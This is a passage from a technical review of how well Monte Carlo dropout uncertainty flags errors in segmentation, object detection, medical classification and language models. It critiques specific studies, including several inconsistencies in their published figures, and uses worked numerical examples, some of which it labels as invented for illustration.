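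Jadhav and French used absolute errors, so their correlations do not show whether this happened. Absolute error treats a pixel that is too dark and one that is too bright in the same way. Consider an image of 10,000 pixels in which a network has invented one vein and missed another:

| Part of the image | Pixels | Error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty background | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Veins shown almost correctly | 900 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
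| Invented vein | 80 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Missed vein | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

The correlation between spread and error is 0.82, which most readers would consider good. Without the missed vein it would be 0.95. Grouping the large errors by sign would show the problem, because the average spread is 0.4 where the image is much too bright and zero where it is much too dark.

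## Segmentation and object detection: missed against false objects

Researchers can count both missed and false objects in segmentation and in object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects and names them. But most calculate uncertainty only for the objects the network has found, so their results don't show whether dropout reveals both kinds of error equally well. They do show that dropout can help to expose false objects. There is much less evidence on missed objects, and it suggests that how well dropout reveals a missed object depends on how close the network came to detecting it.

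### Why most of the uncertainty lies on borders

The logit is positive inside a tumour and negative in the tissue around it, so it must cross zero somewhere between them. The probability of tumour there is 50%, so predictive entropy is at its maximum. The dropout spread is usually highest there too, because saturation reduces it least.

Borders can also be hard to place. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) describes a brain scan in which entropy was 1.8 times as high at the edge of the tumour as in its interior. The swelling around a brain tumour often fades into healthy tissue, so even expert radiologists find its extent hard to judge. The network had outlined this tumour almost perfectly, with a Dice score of 0.980. Dice is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap.

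If a network misses a whole tumour, the logit stays below zero throughout it, so there is no predicted border where uncertainty would be high. The uncertainty map then gives a warning only if the logit came close to zero, although every such miss counts equally as one missed tumour. If the logit peaked at −0.5, the probability is 38% and the entropy is 0.66, so the tumour would show up as an isolated bright patch on the map. If it peaked at −4, the probability is 2% and the entropy is 0.09, the same as for ordinary background, so the map gives no warning.

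Uncertainty is also a poor guide to which border pixels are wrong. Saumya B (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, tested a U-Net on brain MRI images, using 50 dropout runs per image. Along the predicted borders, the correlation between dropout variance and error was between −0.001 and 0.046. This is understandable, because the pixels along a predicted border all have probabilities near 50%, so their variances should differ little. Tumours that the network missed entirely had no predicted border, so this part of the analysis excluded them.

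Over whole images, the ordinary correlation was 0.30 to 0.38 and the rank correlation only 0.11 to 0.12. Saumya B concludes that dropout variance gives limited help in finding errors. The rank correlation is less discouraging than it looks, however, because it cannot be high when errors are rare. If a fraction *π* of pixels are wrong and no two pixels have the same uncertainty, then

$$\rho=(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{3\pi(1-\pi)}$$

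Tumour made up about 1.66% of the pixels. Together with the network's precision and recall, this implies that roughly 0.6% of pixels were wrong, so even a perfect uncertainty score would have reached a rank correlation of only 0.13. The observed correlations correspond to an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher. The rarity of errors does not explain the result along borders, where errors are common.

### Overconfident errors on brain tumours

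An AUROC above 0.9 can still hide serious errors. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) tested MC dropout on 126 patients from BraTS21, a public collection of brain tumour scans with reference outlines. The networks had to mark the whole tumour, its core and the enhancing tumour, the part that lights up after an injection of contrast agent. Doctors use this part to judge whether treatment is working and to guide biopsies.

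The first network, SegResNet, came already trained, and the researchers added dropout only at prediction time. They trained the second, a U-Net called UNet-Res, from scratch with dropout on, as the Bayesian derivation requires. Both used 20 runs and a drop rate of 0.2. Keeping dropout on changed the average Dice score by less than 0.01 in every region:

| Region | SegResNet, dropout off | SegResNet, dropout on | UNet-Res, dropout off | UNet-Res, dropout on |
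|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.880 | 0.885 |
| Tumour core | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.762 | 0.756 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.710 | 0.714 |

The two networks also looked equally good at detecting their own errors, but their entropy on the enhancing tumour was very different:

| | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for wrong voxels, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.975 |
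| AUROC for wrong voxels, mutual information | 0.981 | 0.969 |
| Average entropy, whole tumour | 0.296 | 0.113 |
| Average entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |

UNet-Res had almost no entropy on the enhancing tumour, even in patients for whom its Dice score there was below 0.6, so a doctor could not have told these patients from the well-segmented ones by looking at the entropy. With SegResNet, entropy rose with the error.

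Uncertainty can detect errors with an AUROC of 0.975 and still give no warning of a missed lesion. Suppose a network gets 1,000 voxels wrong. Of these, 950 lie along borders and have higher uncertainty than every correct voxel. The other 50 make up a missed lesion and have the same uncertainty as the correct background. The AUROC is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Easy background also dominates the comparison. In the BraTS21 scans, 98.5% of voxels had a predicted probability below 5%.

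It is hard to say why UNet-Res was overconfident, because the networks differed in architecture, accuracy and training as well as in how they used dropout. Training with dropout penalises disagreement between masks, so UNet-Res had learned to give similar outputs whichever units were missing. SegResNet had not learned to handle these masks, so its higher entropy may partly reflect the disruption caused by dropout rather than a better ability to identify likely errors. Its probabilities were underconfident in all three regions, which fits this explanation.

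Wong and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.915 for UNet-Res on the enhancing tumour, which looks wrong. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction is right, calculated here over voxels that either belonged to the tumour or had a predicted probability above 0.1. A gap of 0.915 would mean that the network was confidently wrong about nearly all of these voxels. But with a Dice score of 0.714, more than half of the voxels in either the predicted or the true tumour would be correct. The low entropy is a separate measurement, but this inconsistency is a good reason to repeat the experiment before relying on it.

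The study also does not show whether dropout is worse at flagging missed tumour or false tumour. Either error can lower the Dice score, and the researchers did not report the two separately.

### From pixels to patients

Wong and colleagues also sorted patients by SegResNet's average entropy. The median Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.835 in the most uncertain quarter, compared with 0.925 in the least uncertain quarter. Average entropy was therefore somewhat useful for choosing scans to review.

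It was less useful with UNet-Res. In one patient, its Dice score for the whole tumour was only 0.552, but the average entropy was just three times that of an easy case. The entropy was also highest away from the main error, so a doctor who followed the map would have looked in the wrong place.

The method of combining voxel uncertainties into one score can favour some errors over others. A round tumour 40 voxels across has about 5,000 surface voxels, while a lesion 5 voxels across has about 80. If the score is the total uncertainty, a patient with one large, well-outlined tumour will probably rank as more uncertain than a patient with a small lesion that the network missed. Averaging over the predicted tumour removes much of this size effect, but the average is undefined if the network found no tumour.

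### Scores for individual lesions

In *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection*, Nair, Precup and colleagues (2018) calculated an uncertainty score for each lesion. Multiple sclerosis causes many small lesions in the brain, and doctors follow the disease partly by counting them. The researchers trained and tested a network on scans from 1,064 patients, with ten dropout runs per scan. In large lesions, the network was uncertain mainly along the borders. The smallest lesions, of 3 to 10 voxels, had the most detection errors and the highest uncertainty. Setting aside the most uncertain 2% of lesions improved the results for the rest.

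This is encouraging, because small lesions are the easiest to miss and made up 40% of the total. But the score itself favours them. For a lesion made up of voxels with uncertainties *U*ᵢ, it is

$$U_{\text{lesion}}=\sum_i \log U_i$$

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so every extra voxel lowers the score. With an uncertainty of 0.3 at each voxel, a lesion of 4 voxels scores −4.8 and one of 60 voxels scores −72. Even with twice the uncertainty at every voxel, the larger lesion would score −31 and still rank as more certain. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that this sum produces the ranking, and argue that the ranking makes sense because a large lesion provides more evidence that something is there. But a score based on size alone would also have ranked small lesions as least certain. For medium and large lesions, where the network made few errors, removing the uncertain ones made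 the results slightly worse.

Bhat, Kuijf and colleagues (2021), in *Using Uncertainty Estimation to Reduce False Positives in Liver Lesion Detection*, used uncertainty specifically to remove false lesions. They ran a network on MRI scans with 20 dropout runs, then gave a second, simpler classifier two facts about each lesion the network had marked: its average entropy and its largest diameter. False lesions tended to be smaller than real ones. The classifier learned from the scans of 5 patients, and the test set had 17. The figures below are averages over five trained networks:

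| Network | Real lesions before | Real lesions after | False lesions before | False lesions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 75 | 72.8 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| Drop rate 0.3 | 75 | 73.0 | 38.6 | 3.3 |
| Drop rate 0.5 | 75 | 73.8 | 29.0 | 2.7 |

With a drop rate of 0.5, the classifier removed about 91% of the false lesions and lost 1.2 real ones. Dropout does not explain all of the reduction, since the same procedure removed 79% of the false lesions from a network without dropout, which still provided the diameter and an entropy from its single output. But dropout left fewer false lesions and kept slightly more real ones, which is the clearest practical benefit among the lesion studies.

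Neither study measured uncertainty on lesions that the network had missed entirely. Nair and colleagues calculated it within detected lesions. A low detection threshold can turn a faint response into a candidate lesion with an uncertainty score, but a lesion that produces no response never becomes a candidate. They report fewer missed lesions after filtering because the filter set uncertain cases aside, not because the network found more lesions. In one of their examples, the filter removed a real lesion, creating a new miss.

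Bhat and colleagues state that their method could not correct missed lesions. These lesions were so small that a clean-up step, which smooths the predicted outlines, would remove them as noise. The uncertainty map might still have contained a trace of them, but the classifier only received the parts of the map where a lesion had survived the clean-up.

A direct test would compare the uncertainty at every real lesion the network left unmarked with the uncertainty in similar patches of healthy tissue. If the two were the same, the uncertainty map would be useless for finding missed lesions, even if it worked well on false ones.

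### Missed vessels that do raise uncertainty

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) comes closer to this test and finds the reverse of what the leaf-vein experiment suggested. Maganti trained a U-Net to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina and used 30 dropout runs to estimate its uncertainty. Uncertainty tended to rise where the network missed vessels less than two pixels wide, but it was usually low where the network mistook bright reflections or spots for vessels. Maganti calls these false vessels the most dangerous errors for clinical use.

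The variance formula is consistent with this once the sigmoid is included. The network's only dropout layer came just before the final layer, so the spread of the logit should grow with the size of the contributions, as in the earlier examples. A false vessel with strong contributions would then have a large spread in its logit, but its probability would vary little because the sigmoid saturates. A thin vessel has weaker contributions, but its probability may be close to 50%, where small changes in the logit have the most effect.

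The table gives an example with the study's drop rate of 0.3. It assumes 64 equal contributions and a constant of −4 that makes "background" the default. The last column is mutual information, the measure the study used.

| Case | Sum of contributions | Logit | Probability of vessel | Spread of logit | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin vessel, narrowly missed | 3.5 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.29 | 0.010 |
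| Vessel missed entirely | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3% | 0.04 | 0.00002 |
| False vessel on a bright spot | 9 | 5 | 99% | 0.74 | 0.002 |

The false vessel has the largest spread before the sigmoid function, but the narrowly missed vessel has five times as much mutual information. A vessel missed entirely has the least mutual information. Thin vessels are likely to be near misses because they are nearly all border, with no interior where the network could make confident predictions.

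The training method probably helped too. Vessels cover only 10 to 15% of a retinal photograph, so half of the training loss weighted errors on vessel pixels four times as heavily as errors on background. If a pixel has a probability *r* of being vessel, the prediction that minimises this half of the loss is 4*r*/(1 + 3*r*). A faint streak with a 10% chance of being a vessel therefore gets a predicted probability of 31%, which raises its entropy from 0.33 to 0.62. The network would still label it as background, but with much less confidence. The other half of the loss was based on the Dice score, so the actual effect may have differed.

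The leaf-vein network predicted brightness directly, without a final sigmoid function. The steep veins also sent almost no signal to the probe, whereas thin retinal vessels are faint but still visible in a photograph. The two results are compatible, because dropout may flag a structure that the network partly detects and miss one that leaves no trace in the data.

Maganti gives no counts of flagged and unflagged vessels, so the size of the difference is unknown. Maganti also warns of thin vessels that the network confidently labels as background, which would correspond to the second row of the table. Dropout's overall AUROC for detecting wrong pixels is also inconsistent, at 0.722 in the main comparison and 0.838 in a later one with the same number of runs.

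Maganti also tried rotating and flipping the photograph and measuring how much the prediction changed. This measure had an AUROC of 0.881 and raised uncertainty on missed thin vessels more consistently than dropout did, possibly because the network responds differently to a thin vessel when it runs in another direction. It did not reliably catch the false vessels either, since a bright streak can still look like a vessel after rotation.

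### Segmentation under distribution shift

Dropout ranked errors almost as well when Maganti applied the network to two new collections of retinal photographs. The Dice score fell from 0.791 to 0.727 and 0.726, while the AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. One of the collections came from children, and the photographs in both were taken with different cameras.

Artificial damage to the photographs did more harm. With slight noise and blur, the Dice score fell from 0.764 to 0.517 and the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.648. With strong noise, blur and a loss of resolution, the Dice score fell to 0.186, but the AUROC was 0.655, almost the same as under slight damage. A network's loss of accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its uncertainty estimates have worsened.

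Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared dropout with simpler and more expensive methods on street scenes. In one test, they added noise, blur and other damage to real photographs. In the other, they used a driving simulator to lower the sun from midday to below the horizon and to increase the rain. The AUROC for wrongly labelled pixels, pooled over all levels of change, was:

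| Method | Damaged photographs | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single ordinary prediction | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |

Dropout was the best of the three on damaged photographs but the worst in the simulator, where the extra runs gave no advantage over a single prediction. Because the figures combine mild and severe conditions, they do not show which method would be best on a dark, wet road. They also give every wrong pixel equal weight. When the network labels a pedestrian as road, it both misses the pedestrian and adds false road, but this error may cover few pixels compared with harmless errors along the kerb.

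Detecting unfamiliar scenes is not enough to identify wrong pixels. In another test on the simulator, Postels and colleagues evaluated DDU, which measures how far a network's internal features are from those of the training data. Its AUROC for wrong pixels was 0.467, slightly worse than chance.

### Object detectors and the boxes they do not draw

Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested dropout in three object detectors. The detectors had learned from ordinary photographs in a collection called COCO. The researchers then tested them on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of objects in bad weather, paintings, handmade models, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. They measured accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding objects and placing boxes correctly. For tattoos, the results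 were:

| Detector | mAP, photographs | mAP, tattoos | Entropy, photographs | Entropy, tattoos | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 0.796 | 1.569 | 97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 0.0092 | 0.0112 | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 0.0936 | 0.1247 | 33% |

All three detectors lost more than two-thirds of their accuracy, but entropy roughly doubled only in Faster R-CNN. Müller and colleagues suggest that the other two, which predict all their boxes in a single stage, are inherently overconfident.

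The way the researchers measured entropy could explain part of the difference. Faster R-CNN divides probability among all the classes, so its entropy can keep growing as more classes become plausible. The other two models make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and the researchers averaged the entropies of these predictions. COCO has 80 classes, so multiplying the YOLOv8x averages by 80 gives total entropies of 0.74 bits for photographs and 0.90 for tattoos. If nearly all of this entropy came from one plausible class, the total could not exceed 1 bit, so it could not have risen much further.

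Entropy did not always rise as accuracy fell in Faster R-CNN either. The detector was least accurate on sketches, with an mAP of 0.059 and an entropy of 1.310. It was more accurate on handmade models, with an mAP of 0.102, but its entropy was also higher, at 1.505.

Missed objects are left out of these entropy averages because a detector only reports boxes whose confidence is above a threshold. Suppose a detector gives four objects probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, and the threshold is 0.40. Their average entropy is 0.67 bits. On an unfamiliar image, the probabilities fall to 0.90, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.30. The detector now misses two of the four objects, but the average entropy of the remaining two is 0.68 bits, almost the same as before. With the missed objects included, the average would be 0.79 bits.

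The same problem affects the score that Müller and colleagues used to judge how well uncertainty ranks errors. They discarded the most uncertain boxes step by step and measured what share of the remaining boxes were correct. The score covers only boxes that the detector drew, so missing a real car does not lower it. They compared ordinary dropout with DropBlock, which switches off whole patches of a network's internal image instead of scattered units. In RT-DETRx, DropBlock had the better ranking score, 0.813 against 0.726, but a lower mAP, 0.420 against 0.484. In the example images, the detector with DropBlock drew fewer false boxes but also missed cars that the detector with ordinary dropout found.

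## Classification under distribution shift, and cases where uncertainty is lower on errors

Researchers often test a classifier's uncertainty by damaging familiar images step by step. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) established this approach. The study rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and added noise, blur and other damage to photographs at five levels of severity. As the damage grew, accuracy fell and the probabilities became less well calibrated for every method tested. Deep ensembles generally performed best. On badly damaged photographs, MC dropout tended to be better calibrated than a single network with rescaled probabilities, but worse than an ensemble.

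Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, argues that calibration error is an unfair test of methods like dropout. Suppose observations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean *θ*, and a model's posterior for *θ* is a standard normal distribution. Averaged over *θ*, the model gives every observation a 50% chance of being below zero. If the true *θ* is 0.5, only 31% of observations will be below zero, so the calibration error never reaches zero, however many observations there are, even though 0.5 is a likely value under the posterior.

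Gopal's alternative is a posterior predictive check, which compares the real result with results simulated from the model:

1. Draw one dropout mask and apply it to the whole test set.
2. Draw a label for each image from the probabilities that this mask gives.
3. Calculate the calibration error of the averaged predictions on the simulated labels.
4. Repeat many times, and see whether the error on the real labels falls within the simulated range.

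Gopal recalibrated the CIFAR-10 networks that Ovadia and colleagues had trained and applied this check to them. As simulated zooming blurred the photographs more, dropout's calibration error rose sharply but stayed within the range, as did its loss of accuracy. The networks failed on some other kinds of damage, such as Gaussian noise.

This check is more favorable to dropout, but a model can pass it by making vague predictions. In a test on a simple curve with a gap in the training data, dropout and an ensemble both passed inside the gap, although dropout's simulated range was more than three times as wide as the ensemble's. The check is also applied to a whole test set at once, so a classifier can pass even if its wrong answers have the lowest uncertainty.

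### A cough detector with more certain errors

The clearest reported reversal comes from sound recordings. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used 20 dropout runs on an existing network that detects coughs in recordings. Their main test set was half of Coswara, a collection of recordings that volunteers made on their own devices. This half had 12,161 recordings, of which 22% were coughs and the rest included speech, breathing and background noise. The network classified a recording as a cough only when the predicted probability of a cough was at least 0.7.

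Predictive entropy averaged 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for right ones. Keeping the half with the lowest entropy therefore made accuracy worse. The same happened to a smaller extent on ESC-50, a cleaner collection in which only 2% of the clips are coughs:

| Test set | Accuracy, all predictions | Accuracy, surest half |
|---|---|---|
| Coswara | 78.2% | 60.4% |
| ESC-50 | 97.2% | 95.3% |

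The Coswara figures imply that the surest half contained about 91% of all the errors. The other half was 96% right.

The network's precision and recall imply that about 82% of its errors were false positives. Solkhan and colleagues listened to 186 false positives obtained with an adjusted decision threshold. Of these, 61% were speech, mostly people saying letters or counting aloud, and 9% contained no sound. The network made these mistakes confidently and repeated them in every run.

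Mutual information was close to zero for both right and wrong predictions. The difference in predictive entropy must therefore have come almost entirely from the average entropy of the single runs, which the standard method treats as aleatoric. One ordinary prediction should have shown nearly the same reversal. In the reversal derived earlier, dropout spread shrinks as structure disappears, whereas here the runs disagreed too little to help identify any kind of error.

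Class balance and the decision threshold could produce much of the reversal. A recording that the network calls a cough has a probability of at least 0.7, so its entropy cannot exceed 0.61. A recording that it calls something else can have a probability near 0.5, where the entropy is 0.69. Most right answers were non-coughs and most wrong answers were false coughs, so comparing right with wrong largely meant comparing one predicted class with the other. The counts in the next table follow from the study's precision and recall, but the entropies are invented:

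| Outcome | Recordings | Assumed average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cough, detected | 2,239 | 0.30 |
| False cough | 2,186 | 0.41 |
| Non-cough, recognised | 7,271 | 0.65 |
| Cough, missed | 465 | 0.62 |

Average entropy is about 0.57 for right answers and 0.45 for wrong ones, close to the averages in the study. But among the recordings classified as coughs, the false ones have higher entropy than the real ones. A user who reviewed only reported coughs could therefore find it helpful to rank them by entropy, even though entropy is misleading across all recordings. Solkhan and colleagues did not report entropy for the four groups, so we don't know whether this happened in their study.

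Distribution shift probably contributed too, since unfamiliar sounds made up over 40% of the reported coughs. But the study has no comparison with recordings like those the network was trained on, so it can't separate the effect of shift from the effects of class balance and the threshold.

Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The network's average confidence was 16.5 percentage points above its accuracy, which puts the average confidence at about 95%. Two-class predictions with that average confidence cannot have an average entropy above 0.21, but the reported entropies imply an average of 0.54. Dropout might explain the higher entropy by making the predictions less confident, but Solkhan and colleagues say the predictions averaged over dropout runs closely matched the ordinary ones.

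A second result is just as hard to explain. Solkhan and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, here 8.57, to make the network less confident. With two classes, this does not change how predictions rank by confidence, and entropy gives the same ranking. Yet they report that keeping only the half of predictions with the highest rescaled confidence raised accuracy by more than 11 points. They had also changed the decision threshold, but that altered too few predictions to account for the difference. Someone should repeat the entropy calculation before relying on the size of the reversal.

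Their most useful warning of an error was the distance between a recording's features inside the network and those of correctly detected coughs. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each feature normally varies. Among reported coughs, a large distance suggested a false one, with an AUROC of 0.86. Among the other recordings, a small distance suggested a missed cough, with an AUROC of 0.82. Because the meaning of the distance depended on the prediction, a program that treated every large distance as a warning would have overlooked the missed coughs.

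The distance also needed recalibration. With a cut-off of 39.5, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 82% on the validation recordings but only 34% on the test recordings. Solkhan and colleagues had calculated the normal range of features from the validation coughs, so those coughs looked closer to normal than new ones did.

### Unfamiliar exercises and a failure to abstain

A classifier may be useless on unfamiliar inputs even when it gives them higher uncertainty. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, whose flat risk curve was discussed earlier, provides an example. The network learned 120 actions from three-dimensional joint positions recorded in a studio, and recognised 63% of them when tested on new people. The researchers then gave it two-dimensional joint positions from gym videos.

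Dropout's predictive entropy separated the gym videos from the studio recordings with an AUROC of 0.81. Disagreement among three separately trained networks reached 0.98. The confidence of a single ordinary prediction reached 0.94, so the 20 dropout runs used more computation than a single prediction and separated the two sets less well.

On the gym videos alone, the risk stayed near 100%, and no ranking could have lowered it much. The paper gives the accuracy both as below 1% and as 1.6%. Even at 1.6%, a perfect ranking would leave a risk of 96.8% in the most certain half of the predictions. The reported risk for that half was 99.4%, which would suggest a reversed ranking if accuracy was 1.6% but not if it was 0.6%. The correct answers are too few and the accuracy figures too uncertain to tell whether dropout ranked the predictions badly.

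It is better evidence of a failure to abstain. At 50% coverage, a program accepts half of the gym videos no matter how high their uncertainty scores are. A fixed threshold chosen on the studio recordings could reject more than half. Suppose the uncertainty scores for both kinds of input follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that rejects 5% of studio recordings would then reject about 34% of gym videos with dropout and 90% with the ensemble. With dropout, the program would still comment on the exercises in about two-thirds of the gym videos, and be wrong about nearly all of those.

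### Missed eye disease

In medical classification, labeling a sick patient as healthy is the counterpart of an erasure. *Not Just How Much, But Where* studies this error in diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can lead to blindness. The networks graded 7,948 test photographs from 0 (no disease) to 3 (severe). Patients at grades 2 and 3 need treatment.

The paper's main proposal is to divide mutual information among the classes, so that a hospital can refer patients when the uncertainty concerns a dangerous grade. For a class *k* with average probability *μ*ₖ, the share is approximately

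$$C_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{2\mu_k}$$

Dividing by the average probability stops the score from vanishing for rare classes, whose probabilities are usually small and so have little variance. But the approximation can fail when the runs are very uneven. Suppose 29 of 30 runs give severe disease a probability of 1% and one gives it 40%. The approximation gives 0.107, while the exact share is 0.030.

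The paper calls the approximation reliable when the next term in the expansion is less than 30% as large as this one. By that standard, dropout was least reliable on the severest grade:

| Grade | MC dropout | Bayesian network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| 1 | 72% | 97% | 91% |
| 2 | 54% | 82% | 92% |
| 3 | 22% | 63% | 85% |

The Bayesian network in the middle column learned a distribution over its weights during training instead of using dropout masks. The percentages measure how often a formula is accurate, not how often the uncertainty identifies a mistake. They also show that dropout's probabilities for severe disease tended to be skewed, with a few runs giving much higher values than the rest.

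A separate test referred the most uncertain 20% of patients to a doctor and measured the share of the remaining patients with grade 2 or 3 whom the network had called safe. With dropout, this share was 29% when referrals were based on predictive entropy and 46% when they were based on mutual information. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 87.1% and 86.4%, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. Predictive entropy also did better than the per-class scores, so on this task the disagreement between dropout runs was less useful than total uncertainty.

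The order changed with the Bayesian network, where the share was 40% with entropy and 34% with mutual information. The paper's table of errors implies that it was 37% with no referrals, so referral by entropy seems to have made the network miss disease more often.

But the share also depends on how many sick patients each score referred. The network missed 655 of the 1,777 patients who needed treatment. Referral by entropy reduced this to about 413, and referral by mutual information to about 401. If doctors had diagnosed every referred patient correctly, the two scores would have been almost equally safe. Entropy looked worse because it also referred many sick patients whom the network had recognised, so the missed patients were a larger share of a smaller group. The paper does not give the corresponding referral numbers for dropout, so the 29% and 46% could exaggerate the difference in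 the same way.

The rarity of a class does not alone determine whether its uncertainty rises or falls. In a controlled test in the paper, cutting one type of clothing to a tenth of its usual frequency in the training images raised the variance of its predicted probability from 0.0014 to 0.0038. In Gruber and Buettner's image generators, by contrast, variance fell while the bias for a rare digit rose.

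### Covered faces and darkened X-rays

Whether uncertainty helps can depend on the type of damage. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) studied networks that recognise facial expressions. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among five separately trained networks, so their results apply to dropout only indirectly.

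At the highest level of damage, this disagreement distinguished damaged photographs from undamaged ones with an average AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for the confidence of one network. The advantage was largest for pixelation, at 0.111, and for Gaussian noise, at 0.077. On photographs with the centre of the face covered, disagreement scored 0.042 lower than the single network's confidence.

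Covering the face removes information that all five networks need, so they may have agreed on whatever the rest of the picture suggested. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because blur and pixelation also remove information, and disagreement beat plain confidence on both. The difference may be that covering the face removes whole features, such as the nose and mouth, while pixelation distorts them in ways that each network handles differently. Inoshita and Ueno did not test this.

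That test was about damaged photographs, not wrong labels. For deciding which predictions to reject, plain confidence was better overall than disagreement, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.073 against 0.086.

Bungert and colleagues tested error detection with dropout itself on four medical tasks. The table gives the AURC when the score is the probability of the predicted class from one ordinary prediction or from averaged dropout runs:

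| Task and images | Ordinary prediction | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, familiar | 15.3% | 14.9% |
| Chest X-rays, new source | 23.1% | 22.1% |
| Lung nodules, familiar | 6.69% | 5.80% |
| Lung nodules, unfamiliar types | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| Cells, new laboratory batches | 32.4% | 31.8% |
| Cells, damaged images | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| Skin lesions, unfamiliar types | 49.3% | 49.3% |

Dropout was the best method overall, but its advantage was usually small. On skin lesions, its published results were identical to those of the ordinary prediction, both on familiar images and under each kind of shift, so the dropout masks apparently made almost no difference to that network. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested prevented silent failures reliably enough for high-stakes medical use.

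Their averages also combine opposite effects. On chest X-rays, dropout made error detection worse at every level of darkening but improved it when they brightened the images. Averaging the two would suggest that dropout makes little difference to X-rays of the wrong brightness, but it would make error detection worse at a hospital whose machine underexposes them. The variance formula may explain this if darkening weakens the contributions inside the network, but Bungert and colleagues did not measure those contributions.

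### Spread that follows training and some errors

*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. The researchers trained ten networks on between 138 and 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. At intervals during training, they measured the average dropout spread on 34,860 other images, using 30 runs and a drop rate of 0.1.

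The spread was lower for networks with more training data, as it should be if it measures epistemic uncertainty. During training, the spread first fell along with the loss on the validation images, then rose with it as the networks began to overfit. All eight findings showed the same pattern, even though many individual predictions stayed close to 0 or 1.

This is encouraging, given Osband and colleagues' proof that spread at a fixed drop rate need not respond to more data. But the comparison is not quite fair, because every network trained for 150 passes through its own data in batches of 48, so the network with the most images had about 1,000 times as many weight updates as the one with the fewest. Some of the difference in spread could come from the extra training. The results are also averages over whole test sets. They show that spread can help someone choose when to stop training a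 network, but they don't show that it can identify which patient's X-ray the network has misread.

Hauke and colleagues separately tested how well individual errors could be detected, using 500 X-rays from the same hospital. Ranking predictions by how close their probability was to 0.5 detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.74. Adding the dropout spread raised this to 0.77 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.014 to 0.033), so the spread contained some information about errors that the ordinary prediction lacked. They did not report an AUROC for the spread alone, test images from another hospital, or distinguish missed findings from false ones.

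They also gave the results to GPT-5.1, a language model, which had to accept each finding or ask for a further check. It flagged 63% of the errors when given the probability and spread as plain numbers, and 79% when the researchers turned both numbers into a label of "elevated risk" or "normal". A label based on the probability alone raised detection by 11 percentage points, compared with 16 for the label that included spread. Much of the improvement therefore came from the format.

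The labels were most useful for findings with above-average spread, where the share of findings on which the language model accepted a wrong answer fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Most of this reduction came from sending more findings for review. The language model asked for further checks on 84% of these findings instead of 66%, so it accepted about half as many answers. Accepting half as many at random would have cut the share to about 4%, so the labels also helped the language model choose which answers to accept.

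## Language models: false answers given consistently

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so MC dropout can treat each step as a classification. But runs with different dropout masks soon produce different texts, and comparing their probabilities position by position then makes little sense.

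Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, avoid this problem by fixing the text first. Their method for mathematics questions has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and final answer with dropout off.
2. With dropout on, the model processes this same text *T* times, each time with a different mask, and writes nothing new.
3. At each token *j* of the final answer, the mutual information *I*ⱼ measures how much the passes disagree about the token that belongs there.
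4. An average over the *n* tokens of the final answer turns this disagreement into a confidence score:

$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-I_j)$$

Suppose the final answer is the single token "7". Four of five passes give "7" a probability of 98% and "8" a probability of 2%, and the fifth gives the reverse. The mutual information is 0.42 and the confidence is 0.58, even though "7" still has the higher average probability. If all five passes gave "7" a probability of 98%, the confidence would be 1, whether or not "7" was correct.

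Few people use dropout this way, partly because it takes more computation. Ma and colleagues found that the estimates settled after about five passes, which take roughly five times as much computation as a single pass. Outsiders also can't usually switch dropout on in a proprietary model. Many large language models are thought to have been trained without dropout, though developers don't always publish this detail. The passes of such a model may disagree simply because the masks disrupt it, as may have happened with SegResNet on brain tumours.

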